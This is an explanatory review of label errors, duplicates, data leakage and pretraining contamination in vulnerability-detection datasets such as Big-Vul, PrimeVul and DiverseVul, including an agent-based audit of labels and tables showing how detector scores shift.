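Testing only the old version of a program can easily mislead. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) audited a benchmark of scripts for reproducing known vulnerabilities. Of 30 scripts that seemed to trigger their flaw, 20 did the same on the repaired program. One of them, written for a flaw in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections, called a function with an empty argument, which also crashes the repaired version. The real flaw involves a malformed field in a message. In a separate check, 7 of 19 scripts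 reported a vulnerability even on harmless input. These scripts all come from one benchmark, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

The agent in *VulValidate* also has to trace the fault to the labelled function. In one Big-Vul case the labelled function was `ipow`, but the fault occurred in `print_object`. Finally, the agent saves the evidence, tries to repeat the experiment from the saved files, and assigns one of four outcomes:

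- **Confirmed:** an input made the complete old function cause a real defect, and the evidence traces the defect to that function.
- **Label correction:** the attack ran and found no defect in the function, the evidence passes seven checks, and the source code explains why the label is wrong.
- **Attacked but undecided:** the attack ran, but the evidence supports neither of the first two outcomes.
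- **Not successfully measured:** the agent never got a usable result, for instance because the old program would not build.

A label can count as "confirmed" even if the defect is not the one in the CVE record, the listed fix does not remove it, or an attacker cannot reach it. A fault present both before and after the fix can therefore count. This standard is reasonable for a dataset that labels functions only as "vulnerable", but it makes the confirmed share a generous estimate of how many labels are right for the right reason.

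### Why a failed attack does not prove safety

A single input that overflows a buffer proves that a function has a flaw, but inputs that cause no trouble, however many there are, prove only that those inputs are harmless. `read_name` handles names of up to 64 characters correctly, so a tester who tries only short names will see nothing wrong. The seven checks exist to rule out failures of this kind.

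| Check | What the agent must record | How a test could mislead without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured execution | A script that repeats the run, real exit codes and full logs | The build failed and nothing ran |
| Function execution | A trace showing that the labelled function ran | The program rejected the message before calling `read_name` |
| Attack input | A saved input aimed at the suspected flaw | Every test message contained a short name |
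| Oracle relevance | A reason to expect that the oracle can observe this flaw | The overflow overwrote nearby memory without causing a crash |
| Search scope | The entry points and values tried, the time spent and the reason for stopping | The tester stopped at 60 characters and reported only that nothing had happened |
| Source completeness | A comparison with the full function in the project's history | A Big-Vul entry has 23 lines of a 129-line function, omits the flaw and runs cleanly |
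| Patch execution | Evidence that the disputed line or branch ran | Two Big-Vul functions ran, but not the branches that the fix had changed |

Passing all seven checks is still not enough. If C₁ to C₇ are the checks and R is an explanation based on the source code, the rule for correcting a label is:

correction = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C₇ ∧ R

The symbol ∧ means "and". For example, R might be that an earlier line already rejects names that are too long, and the attack must have tested that line. The label stays undecided if the agent runs out of ideas or the two versions behave alike.

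Even a properly corrected label covers only the suspected flaw under the tested conditions, so the function could contain another flaw that nobody looked for. Running the code also can't resolve every case that Gao and colleagues call undecidable. A test could expose the endless restarts, but no oracle will detect a flaw that breaks an unwritten rule until somebody works out the rule.

### One commit, four labels, one defect

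Commit 3e5cdf1 in Zstandard (zstd), a compression library from Facebook, is the listed fix for a flaw that lets the library write past the end of the buffer a caller sets aside for the compressed data. The commit changed four functions, so Big-Vul labels all four vulnerable, but only one of the changes affects what the program does, and the other three add debugging messages.

The agent suspected a bug in `ZSTD_buildCTable`, which writes tables into the output. In one mode, the function wrote a byte without checking whether any space was left. If the output was already full, the byte would land just past the end.

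The agent needed three rounds to trigger the overflow. In the first, its test program performed the faulty write itself. The memory checker raised an alarm, but no library code had run, so the agent discarded the result. In the second, it tried 40 kinds of input and many output sizes, looking for a size at which an earlier table would end exactly on the last byte. In the third, it built an input of 40 records that made the library use the faulty mode at that size. On this input, the old version wrote one byte past the end of a 192-byte buffer, and the fixed version reported that the buffer was too small.

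The error report placed the bad write in `ZSTD_buildCTable`, and adding the missing check there was enough to stop it. The report also listed `ZSTD_compressSequences_internal`, which had called `ZSTD_buildCTable`, but being in the call chain does not make a function faulty. The caller's disputed line ran three times in each version without causing a fault. The other two functions were not in the call chain, and their disputed lines also ran harmlessly in both versions. The agent confirmed the label on `ZSTD_buildCTable` and corrected the other three.

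Someone reading the commit could have questioned those three labels within minutes, because it only adds messages to those functions. The run was more useful for the fourth function, where it showed that the write happens and how. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2019-11922* attributes the flaw to a race condition, and *VulValidate* gives its assigned type as CWE-362, the entry for race conditions. The run instead showed that a size check was missing. GCVE's *CVE-2019-11922* (2019), a copy of the original CVE record, lists the flaw as an out-of-bounds write, which fits what happened in the run.

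### Results for 35,849 functions

| Outcome | Big-Vul | PrimeVul | DiverseVul | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 4,412 (40.5%) | 5,537 (92.2%) | 10,561 (55.7%) | 20,510 (57.2%) |
| Label correction | 4,730 (43.4%) | 87 (1.4%) | 2,002 (10.6%) | 6,819 (19.0%) |
| Attacked but undecided | 1,480 (13.6%) | 374 (6.2%) | 6,127 (32.3%) | 7,981 (22.3%) |
| Not successfully measured | 278 (2.6%) | 6 (0.1%) | 255 (1.3%) | 539 (1.5%) |
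| Total | 10,900 | 6,004 | 18,945 | 35,849 |

Some functions appear more than once in the pooled figures because the datasets overlap. Counting each distinct function once lowers the confirmed share from 57.2% to 51.3%.

For Big-Vul, the results broadly agree with the manual audits, which estimate that 25% to 54% of labels are correct. Between 40.5% and 56.6% of its labels would be correct, depending on whether none or all of the unsettled ones are right. For DiverseVul, the same calculation gives a range of 56% to 89%. This includes both manual estimates (60% and 65%) but is too wide to conclude much more from, because nearly a third of the labels could be neither confirmed nor corrected.

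PrimeVul's 92.2% suggests that its stricter labelling rules worked. But when Gao and colleagues ran their own filter on 500 PrimeVul samples, human experts agreed that more than a fifth came from patches that did not fix a security flaw. Both results can be right because they measure different things. The agent confirms a label if it can make the function fail in a way that the oracle counts as a defect, whereas Gao and colleagues asked whether the patch removed a condition that could compromise security. The agent could therefore confirm a label by triggering an ordinary crash that does not compromise security.

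### How reliable are the verdicts?

Two of the researchers behind *VulValidate* reviewed a random sample of 581 of the agent's decisions (300 confirmations and 281 corrections) without seeing what it had decided. They supported 90% to 92% of the confirmations, depending on the dataset, and 92.6% to 99% of the corrections. They contradicted 12 decisions and found too little evidence for another 24. In one of the contradicted cases, the agent had corrected the label of a DiverseVul function that overflowed in both versions. In another, the program failed in a caller before the labelled function received the disputed input.

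This review mainly tests whether the agent's decisions follow from its evidence. The reviewers worked from the agent's own inputs and logs, from which they must often have been able to guess the decision, and they applied criteria they had helped write. They didn't review any undecided cases, so the review doesn't measure how many of those a better attack would have settled.

A comparison with the earlier manual audits is more independent:

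| Comparison | Dataset | Functions | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and Risse and colleagues | Big-Vul | 92 | 77.2% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Croft and colleagues | Big-Vul | 63 | 68.2% | 0.36 |
| Risse and colleagues and Croft and colleagues | Big-Vul | 70 | 77.1% | 0.55 |
| Agent and Risse and colleagues | DiverseVul | 87 | 78.2% | 0.50 |

On Big-Vul, the agent agreed with one human team about as well as the two human teams agreed with each other. The comparison slightly favors the agent because it excludes the functions the agent could not decide, which were probably among the hardest.

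Most of the disagreements are over functions that the agent confirmed as vulnerable and Risse and colleagues had judged not vulnerable. The agent confirmed 48 of the 92 Big-Vul functions, and 17 of those 48 fall into this group. In ten of the 17, Risse and colleagues thought the commit had not fixed a security flaw, and in the other seven they had traced the reported flaw to another function in the same commit. The agent may have found a real defect in all 17, but if the label is supposed to mean that the function contains the reported vulnerability, about a third of the 48 confirmations are doubtful.

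The agent disagreed in 20 cases with Croft and colleagues, who accepted labels when in doubt. In 11 of these, it corrected a label they had accepted. For ten of the 11, the recorded cause is in the commit itself, such as a change in spacing or a mass reorganisation of the code. As with Zstandard, many wrong labels seem to be detectable by reading the commit carefully. Running the code is more useful for showing that a suspected flaw is real.

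Running the code can also bring back the problem of missing context. If a test program calls `ResizeOutputTensors` directly with a zero, the function will crash whether or not any real caller could pass one. *VulValidate* requires the test program to preserve the callers' checks, but an agent testing a function separately has to work out what those checks are. Attacks on the whole program avoid this problem.

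The researchers ran the audit once, with one model, so nobody knows how many verdicts would change in a second run. The audit also covers only C and C++.

The audit cost about $60,000, or $1.70 per function, and the agent spent about 20 minutes on each function. The manual audit by Risse and colleagues took about half an hour of expert work per function. Because the experiments are saved, other researchers can repeat most of them without paying for the search again. The audit left 8,520 labels, nearly a quarter of the total, unsettled.

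## How do duplicates and leakage inflate test scores?

A detector's test score is supposed to predict how well it will do on code it has never seen. Even if every label is right, the score can be too high because the test functions, or very similar ones, may also be in the training set. Such duplicates are the simplest form of leakage, which is any way that information about the test examples reaches a model during training.

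### Exact, near and functional duplicates

Exact duplicates differ only in spacing, layout or comments. Near duplicates use different names or numbers, or have a few statements added, removed or changed. Functional duplicates do the same job with code that looks different. Suppose a programmer copies `read_name`, the function whose missing length check allows a buffer overflow. If the programmer only adds a comment, the copy is an exact duplicate. If the programmer also renames it `read_title` and makes it print a message, it is a near duplicate. A rewritten version that copies the characters one by one in a loop instead of calling `memcpy` is a functional duplicate.

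Near duplicates can deserve opposite labels. A copy of `read_name` that reserves 256 characters instead of 64 can't overflow, because the length is never more than 255. A detector is meant to tell those two functions apart, so Croft and colleagues counted near duplicates only if they had the same label. They did not look for functional duplicates.

Duplicates can give a high score to a program that cannot recognise a flaw at all. In a hypothetical test set of 100 functions, 20 are vulnerable, and 15 of those 20 are copies of vulnerable functions in the training set. A program that flags only copies of vulnerable training functions would find those 15 with no false alarms, for a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86. If the 15 copies were removed, it would find none of the other five vulnerable functions, and its F1 would be zero. Near duplicates also help a neural network,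 because it can memorise training examples and tends to treat similar inputs alike.

Most researchers split a dataset at random, typically with 80% of the functions for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. If a test function has k copies elsewhere in the dataset, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.2^k, which is 80% for one copy, 96% for two and over 99% for three.

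### What happens when the duplicates go

Croft and colleagues trained LineVul, a detector based on the code model CodeBERT, five times on each of four datasets. They scored it with and without the test functions that had duplicates in the training set.

| Dataset | Entries with no duplicate | MCC with duplicates | MCC without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 89.9% | 0.284 | 0.244 | 13.9% |
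| Big-Vul | 83.0% | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.0% |
| Juliet | 16.3% | 0.909 | 0.814 | 10.4% |
| D2A | 2.1% | 0.774 | 0.141 | 81.7% |

A review of 30 clusters of duplicates from each dataset found several sources of copies. The mined datasets take code from many versions of the same project, so a function appears again each time someone makes a small update. Some files contain similar functions, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it. Programmers also copy functions into other files under new names. In D2A, a function with several flagged lines enters the dataset several times, and two of the six projects, FFmpeg and Libav, are versions of the same program. On average, each distinct function in D2A has 57 duplicates.

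The drop on D2A came mostly from recall, which fell from 0.630 to 0.049. Nearly all the vulnerable functions the detector had found were copies of training examples. In Big-Vul, by contrast, 94% of the functions are safe, so most of the duplicates probably are too. A detector classifies nearly all safe functions correctly whether or not it saw copies of them in training.

Most of Juliet's entries have duplicates, yet removing them barely lowered the detector's score. Juliet's makers made the test cases by slightly changing templates, so the functions left after deduplication probably still follow patterns that the detector has seen. A small drop in score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is free of leakage. A large drop can also exaggerate the effect of leakage, because the remaining functions are the unusual ones and may be harder for any detector.

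The count of duplicates depends on the definition. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) searched seven datasets for repeated vulnerable/fixed pairs, ignoring differences in whitespace. These repeats made up 54% of CVEfixes but only 0.08% of Big-Vul, where Croft and colleagues had found duplicates for 17% of entries. Li, Bui and colleagues also discarded 94% of Big-Vul because the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions were the same. Those entries appear to be ordinary safe functions that no commit had changed, so the 94% should not be read as a duplication rate.

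Duplicates also occur across datasets that look separate. Ding and colleagues assembled PrimeVul from earlier collections, and about 70% of its vulnerabilities are also in DiverseVul. Training a model on one and testing it on the other is therefore not an independent test.

### VulRepair's 44%

Duplicates distorted a published result more visibly in vulnerability repair, where a model receives a vulnerable function and must write the corrected code. VulRepair's developers reported that 44% of the model's repairs exactly matched the programmer's fix. Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, tried to reproduce this result and noticed that some of the repairs required information found only in the fixed code.

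The dataset combined Big-Vul with CVEfixes, which share many records. Yadav and Wilson found 1,593 repeats within its 6,776 training examples and 91 within its 1,706 test examples. Of the 1,615 distinct test examples, 796 (49%) were also in the training set. The dataset had nevertheless earned an Association for Computing Machinery badge reserved for research materials that have passed an independent audit.

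Yadav and Wilson removed the repeats and retrained VulRepair and three similar models. The training and test sets shared 796 examples, so they ran one version with these deleted from the test set, which left only 819 test examples, and another with them deleted from the training set, which kept the full test set but left less training data. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over six training runs.

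| Model | Original data | Shared examples deleted from test set | Shared examples deleted from training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4 | 13.2 | 8.9 |
| CodeBERT | 33.2 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| UniXcoder | 41.0 | 9.1 | 4.8 |

If VulRepair matched about 13% of the new examples in the original test, it must have matched roughly two thirds of the leaked ones to average 40%. UniXcoder scored slightly higher than VulRepair on the original data but clearly lower on the cleaned data. Random variation between training runs is too small to explain the fall in VulRepair's score, because its worst run on the original data scored 35% and its best run on either cleaned version scored 16%.

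Exact matching makes the effect of the leak look especially large. It counts a correct repair as a failure if it is written differently from the reference fix, so 13% understates how often VulRepair fixes the flaw. A memorised example also supplies the exact text needed for a match.

This clean-up missed some copies. Each example begins with a tag for its weakness type, and Big-Vul and CVEfixes sometimes have different tags for the same function because the NVD revised its records in between. Copies with different tags don't match as text. When Yadav and Wilson compared the examples without their tags, they found another 127 shared between the training and test sets. Deleting those as well reduced VulRepair's score from 13.2% to 10.3%.

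### Identical functions with opposite labels

Exact copies with opposite labels usually lower a score. A detector gives the same answer to identical inputs, so it must get one of them wrong. Such conflicts are rare in Big-Vul and Devign (0.9% of entries), but Croft and colleagues found them in 25% of Juliet entries and 47% of D2A entries.

D2A includes the same function at many commits, and only the copy from the commit that edits the flagged line counts as a repaired bug. In Juliet, the conflicting labels come from helper functions that are dangerous only if they receive certain values. The same helper can appear in both the flawed and the safe version of a test program, so the helper's code alone isn't enough to determine its label.

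When Croft and colleagues deleted the copy labelled safe wherever identical code had conflicting labels, LineVul's MCC rose from 0.910 to 0.999 on Juliet and by less than 0.01 on Big-Vul and Devign. On D2A it rose from 0 to 0.748, because the detector trained with the conflicts had labelled everything safe. Most of that gain depended on duplicates. When they were also removed, the MCC fell to 0.141, so fixing only the conflicts would have greatly overstated how well a detector trained on D2A performs.

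Mining itself produces some contradictory labels. Li, Bui and colleagues found 973 pairs whose vulnerable version was identical to the fixed version in another pair, including 494 in CVEfixes and 351 in Big-Vul. This can happen when a function is repaired twice. If the first repair leaves a second flaw in place, the same code is labeled safe as the result of the first commit and vulnerable as the starting point of the second.

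Most contradictory labels appear only when datasets are merged. *VulValidate* counts 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable across Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, treating functions that differ only in comments or spacing as the same. Of these, 2,707 (10.5%) also appear with the label "safe", but only 497 have both labels within a single dataset.

### Leakage without copies

Deduplication cannot remove every hint. Szolnoki and Antal built a Java dataset with several ready-made ways of dividing it into training and test sets, which they describe in *JavaVulBench* (2026). For one of them they first removed near duplicates, using a measure called Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of elements in two functions, it is the share of elements they have in common:

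J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Deduplication with a threshold of 0.8 gave a result equivalent to an ordinary random split. But scores fell sharply when each project appeared only in the training set or only in the test set, so the detectors had been using something that this kind of deduplication does not remove.

Functions from the same commit may be one source of leakage. Big-Vul takes four vulnerable functions from the Zstandard commit that *VulValidate* examines in detail. If one of them lands in the test set of a random 80/10/10 split, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Even if the functions aren't copies, they share a project's vocabulary, data types and coding habits, so a detector could score well by flagging anything that resembles Zstandard's compressor. Three of the four functions turned out to be harmless, so the detector would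 be rewarded for reproducing incorrect labels.

Random splits may also leak information from later code into the training set. A detector can be trained on code from 2019 and tested on code from 2015, although a detector used in 2015 could not have learned from later fixes. If a project replaces a risky helper function everywhere after discovering a flaw, any code that still calls the old helper must be old, and the recorded flaws are in old code. The detector could then learn to recognise the age of the code instead of the flaw.

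### Random, project-separated and chronological splits

A project-separated split puts all the code from a project in either the training set or the test set. A chronological split trains on older examples and tests on newer ones. Two studies from 2026 compared these splits with a random split of the same data. Loose, Bienhüls and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection*, trained models to recognise commits that fix vulnerabilities, using 88,687 commits in C and C++. Szolnoki and Antal's detectors classify Java methods, the equivalent of functions. The table gives F1 scores. For Loose and colleagues, the scores are from models that were given only the code changes, without commit messages or comments.

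| Study | Model | Random | Project-separated | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose and colleagues | Word-frequency baseline | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Loose and colleagues | CodeBERT | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Loose and colleagues | CodeT5-Large | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Szolnoki and Antal | CodeBERT | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Szolnoki and Antal | GraphCodeBERT | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Szolnoki and Antal | UniXcoder | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
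| Szolnoki and Antal | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.34 |

The baseline in the first row is a simple statistical model that considers only which words occur in a change and how often. It scores nearly as well as the neural networks on the random split, so a score of 0.64 there is poor evidence that a model understands code. Even F1 may overstate how well the models perform. When Loose and colleagues allowed CodeBERT to flag at most 0.5% of harmless commits, it missed 85% of the fixes on the random split and 99% on the project-separated one.

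Scores from chronological tests are even lower, but the passage of time may have little to do with it. Loose and colleagues moved a fixed-size window through the commits in date order and trained a new model at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window advanced. In the later windows, more of the test commits came from projects missing from the training data, and fewer were security fixes, which lowers F1 by itself. The researchers who built the underlying datasets had collected different projects in different periods, so a split by date is partly a split by project. Croft and colleagues had earlier trained LineVul on the oldest part of three mined datasets and tested it on five successively newer parts, and found no significant decline as the test data got newer.

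Some of the Java results also need careful interpretation. CodeBERT scored zero because it labeled every method safe at the default threshold. When measured only on how well it ranked methods by risk, it did as well as UniXcoder on the project-separated split (0.347 against 0.346). DeepSeek-Coder did almost equally well on the random and chronological splits but far worse on unfamiliar projects, so no split is always the hardest.

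Leakage explains only part of the drop in scores when a detector is tested on projects absent from its training data, because unfamiliar projects are also harder. A company that trains a detector on its own past code may reasonably want it to learn the coding habits of that project, and should split the data by date within the project. Splitting by project is the right test for a tool that has to work on anybody's code, though *From Lab to Reality* (2025) points out that it still does not show whether the tool can find vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data were collected. To support a claim about future vulnerabilities in new projects, the test data must be separated from the training data by both project and date.

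Another option is to test on a separate dataset. Li, Bui and colleagues built one by hand-checking examples of 25 dangerous weakness types, with equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions and no overlap with the training data. UniXcoder trained on Big-Vul scored 0.776 on Big-Vul's own test set and 0.519 on the hand-checked set, which is about what guessing would achieve. But a model trained on their cleaned dataset scored higher on the hand-checked set (0.767) than on the cleaned dataset's own test set (0.584). Leakage can't explain a rise, so the difference between scores on two test sets also reflects how hard and how well labelled each set is.

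### Test data seen in pretraining

A careful split keeps test functions out of only the researchers' own training data. Models such as CodeBERT and GPT-4o were already pretrained on huge collections of text and code, which may have included those functions. This overlap is called pretraining contamination.

Yadav and Wilson measured the overlap between pretraining and test data directly for one repair system, because its pretraining data are public. Of the 1,090 functions in its test set, 511 were also in the collection of bug fixes used to pretrain it. For most large models, nobody outside the company can make this count, so researchers have instead deliberately added benchmark data to pretraining collections. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews these experiments, which show that models memorise the test data and use it. In one translation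 experiment, scores were inflated more for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion.

To estimate which vulnerabilities each model could have seen in pretraining, Szolnoki and Antal split their chronological test set into those published before the model's pretraining data ended and those published after. The share a model could have seen ranged from 12% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. If the models had memorised the answers, their scores should be lower on the newer vulnerabilities alone.

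| Model | F1 on all test cases | F1 on cases published after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.444 | 0.480 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 0.302 | 0.286 |

Three of the four did slightly better on the newer cases. Szolnoki and Antal suggest that the older ones are harder. With only 200 test methods, differences this small could be chance, so the result doesn't show whether memorisation occurred. The publication date is also an imperfect boundary, because the vulnerable code was usually public before anyone reported the flaw. A model could have read the function without learning that it was vulnerable. The dataset ends in 2025, so a model pretrained on data from 2026 could have seen every case in it.

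### How many datasets guard against leakage

In their survey of vulnerability data, Nong and colleagues examined 90 datasets for which leakage is a relevant concern, and 49 of them did not address it. Another five used a random split without removing duplicates, so 54 had no effective protection. Of the rest, 15 relied on deduplication, 13 on a chronological split and three on a split by project. Five tried to prevent pretraining contamination, for example by using private industrial code or by rewriting programs to look different but behave the same. Nong and colleagues chose the datasets deliberately rather than at random, so these counts are not estimates for the whole field.

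This neglect is hard to excuse by the effort involved. Checking labels takes hundreds of hours of expert work, whereas splitting by date or project needs only information that most dataset miners already have. Researchers also have to record which functions went into each split. *X-LocVul* (2026) describes a detector tested with grouped and chronological splits, but its developers did not keep that record, so nobody can check whether the separation worked.

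## How much do wrong labels distort vulnerability detectors?

A detector trained on wrong labels learns to flag harmless code, whereas wrong labels in the test set affect only its score. Most published evaluations mix the two effects, since the training and test functions usually come from the same mined dataset and have the same kinds of labeling error. A detector that learned these errors in training therefore scores higher when it repeats them on the test set.

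### What wrong test labels do to precision

Suppose that only a share *a* of the functions labelled vulnerable really are, that every "safe" label is correct, and that the detector flags real and mislabelled vulnerabilities equally often. Of the alarms that count as right (TP), only *a* × TP then point to real vulnerabilities, while the total number of alarms stays the same:

true precision = *a* × TP / (TP + FP) = *a* × reported precision

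For example, a detector with 12 true positives and 28 false positives has a reported precision of 0.30. If half the "vulnerable" labels are wrong, only 6 of its 40 alarms are right, and its true precision is 0.15. Its recall stays at 0.40, because it finds 6 of 15 real vulnerabilities instead of 12 of 30 labeled ones.

A detector loses less precision if it can tell real flaws from label errors, so the size of the fall indicates how well it has learned to do this. If it flags real vulnerabilities twice as often as mislabelled functions, 8 of the 12 hits are real, so its precision falls only to 0.20 and its recall rises to 0.53.

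Croft and colleagues measured the fall in precision on functions their reviewers had checked. All had the label "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct under the original labels and precision was 1. In this case, the formula predicts that precision will fall by the share of wrong labels.

| Dataset | Predicted fall in precision | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 20% | 29% |
| Big-Vul | 46% | 50% |
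| D2A | 71% | 80% |

The measured falls are all slightly larger, so the detectors flagged the mislabelled functions a little more often than the real vulnerabilities. The difference could be due to chance, since the reviewers found only 14 wrong labels in Devign, but there is no sign that the detectors could distinguish between the two groups.

### The same detectors on corrected labels

*VulValidate* separated the two effects using the results of its audit, in which an AI agent attacked every function labelled vulnerable. It trained five detectors on the original labels of Big-Vul and DiverseVul, then scored them against both the original and the corrected test labels. It then retrained each detector on corrected labels and compared the old and new models on a common test set, which excludes every function that the audit had relabelled from vulnerable to safe.

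LineVul and CodeT5 are based on models pretrained on code. The other three represent a function as a graph of its parts. One of them, Devign, comes from the same researchers as the dataset of that name. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Detector | Original model, original labels | Original model, corrected labels | Retrained model, corrected labels | Original model, common set | Retrained model, common set |
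|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.884 | 0.610 | 0.705 | 0.817 | 0.782 |
| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.855 | 0.594 | 0.665 | 0.785 | 0.715 |
| Big-Vul | DeepDFA | 0.678 | 0.634 | 0.646 | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| Big-Vul | Devign | 0.270 | 0.230 | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| Big-Vul | ReVeal | 0.334 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| DiverseVul | CodeT5 | 0.324 | 0.239 | 0.223 | 0.243 | 0.225 |
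| DiverseVul | LineVul | 0.315 | 0.226 | 0.247 | 0.231 | 0.248 |
| DiverseVul | DeepDFA | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.222 | 0.132 | 0.223 |
| DiverseVul | Devign | 0.247 | 0.186 | 0.206 | 0.187 | 0.207 |
| DiverseVul | ReVeal | 0.236 | 0.183 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.196 |

All ten scores fell when the researchers corrected the test labels. LineVul's precision on Big-Vul dropped from 0.907 to 0.467, while its recall barely changed (from 0.809 to 0.816). For every 100 real vulnerabilities it flagged in the corrected test set, LineVul raised 114 false alarms, 82 of them on functions the audit had relabelled.

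AUROC would have made the problem easy to miss. It is the chance that a detector gives a random vulnerable function a higher risk score than a random safe one. LineVul's AUROC fell only from 0.965 to 0.960, because the relabelled functions are a tiny part of a very large safe class.

The corrected test sets differ from the originals in more than their labels. The researchers dropped functions that the audit could not settle, which lowers precision by itself: fewer alarms can count as right, while the false alarms on safe functions remain. The formula can allow for this. If *c* is the share of "vulnerable" labels that the audit confirmed, *w* the share it corrected and P the original precision, a detector that flags every group equally often should have

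new precision = *c* / (*c* + *w* + 1/P − 1)

For LineVul on Big-Vul, this gives 0.43, a little below the measured 0.467. LineVul therefore flagged mislabelled functions almost as readily as real vulnerabilities. On DiverseVul, the same calculation gives 0.158, matching the measured value.

Relabelling accounts for nearly all of the fall in precision on Big-Vul. On DiverseVul, relabelling alone would have reduced LineVul's precision from 0.26 to about 0.23. Most of the further fall to 0.16 comes from dropping the third of the vulnerable functions whose labels were unsettled. The full drop in scores on DiverseVul therefore overstates the effect of its known label errors, although some of the unsettled labels may also be wrong.

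### What retraining changes

On the corrected test sets, retraining raised F1 for four of the five detectors on each dataset. LineVul's false alarms on relabelled Big-Vul functions fell by nearly four fifths. But it also missed more real vulnerabilities, with recall falling from 0.816 to 0.664. One likely reason is that the audit confirmed only 40% of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions, which left the retrained detector with far fewer vulnerable examples to learn from.

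On the common test set, which excludes the relabelled functions, CodeT5, LineVul and Devign all do worse after retraining on Big-Vul, and only DeepDFA keeps its gain. Retraining mainly taught the detectors not to flag harmless functions that change alongside a security fix. That is useful if the corrections are right, but retraining did not make most of the detectors better at separating vulnerable functions from other safe code. On DiverseVul, all four detectors keep their gains on the common set.

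Each score comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. A difference as small as Devign's, 0.246 against 0.240, could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose new alarm thresholds for the three graph-based detectors when they re-scored them on Big-Vul, so the labels alone don't explain those drops.

Clean labels did not produce a strong detector either. The researchers trained all five detectors on the combined corrected versions of Big-Vul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul. The best detector, CodeT5, found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable.

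In an earlier study, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, Nie and colleagues (2023) also found a moderate benefit from cleaning. They report that label errors reduced F1 by an average of 20.7% in the worst case, and that two methods of removing the errors improved performance by 10.4% on average. We can't subtract one figure from the other to get the damage left after cleaning, because the first is for the worst case and the second is an average.

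### From 68% to 3% on PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on Big-Vul. It had an F1 of 68.26% when tested on Big-Vul, but only 3.09% on PrimeVul, their stricter dataset.

| Training data | Test data | F1 | Vulnerabilities missed at a false alarm rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | Big-Vul | 68.26% | 69.14% |
| Big-Vul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 96.83% |
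| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 89.64% |

This fall is not due to wrong labels alone. PrimeVul has more accurate labels than Big-Vul, but its test set also contains no vulnerable functions copied from its training set and comes from later commits. Vulnerable functions are also rarer, at 2.7% of the test set, which by itself lowers F1.

StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 together imply that the version trained on Big-Vul flagged only about 12 of PrimeVul's 695 vulnerable test functions. The model probably learned features of Big-Vul's vulnerable functions that are mostly absent from PrimeVul's. Some of those features may come from Big-Vul's wrong labels, and others from its choice of projects or from duplicates. The rarity of vulnerable functions can't explain why the model flagged so few of them, because rarity affects precision and not recall.

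Training on PrimeVul instead raised the number found to about 85 of 695 and F1 to 18.05%, still 50 points below the Big-Vul result. When *VulValidate* corrected Big-Vul's test labels and dropped unsettled functions, F1 fell by at most 27 points. Wrong test labels therefore probably account for a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it.

### Telling a flaw from its repair

Ding and colleagues also ran their paired test, in which a model must correctly classify both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function. The two versions share at least 80% of their text, and the repair rarely changes the project or coding style, so it is hard for a model to score well by recognising either.

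| Model | Both correct | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.30% | 8.16% | 88.30% | 1.24% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 12.94% | 54.26% | 24.47% | 8.33% |
| Random guessing | 22.70% | 26.24% | 26.42% | 24.65% |

GPT-4 did worse than random guessing, but that comparison makes it look weaker than it is. A random guesser gives the two versions different answers about half the time, so it gets about a quarter of the pairs right by luck. A detector that usually gives similar code the same answer gets no credit for most pairs. When GPT-4 did give different answers, it was right 61% of the time, which suggests a weak ability to recognise the flaw.

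Label errors affect this test too. If neither version has a flaw, a perfect detector would call both safe and fail the pair. But reviewers judged 86% to 92% of PrimeVul's "vulnerable" labels correct, depending on the labelling rule used, so wrong labels can explain only a small part of such low scores, and missing context is a more serious obstacle.

Newer models do better, though the evidence is limited. In a preliminary test in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), deepseek-chat judged 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs correctly. With so few pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points. Comparisons also need care because studies don't all use the same pairs. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a test set of 435 pairs, while Ding and colleagues list 564.

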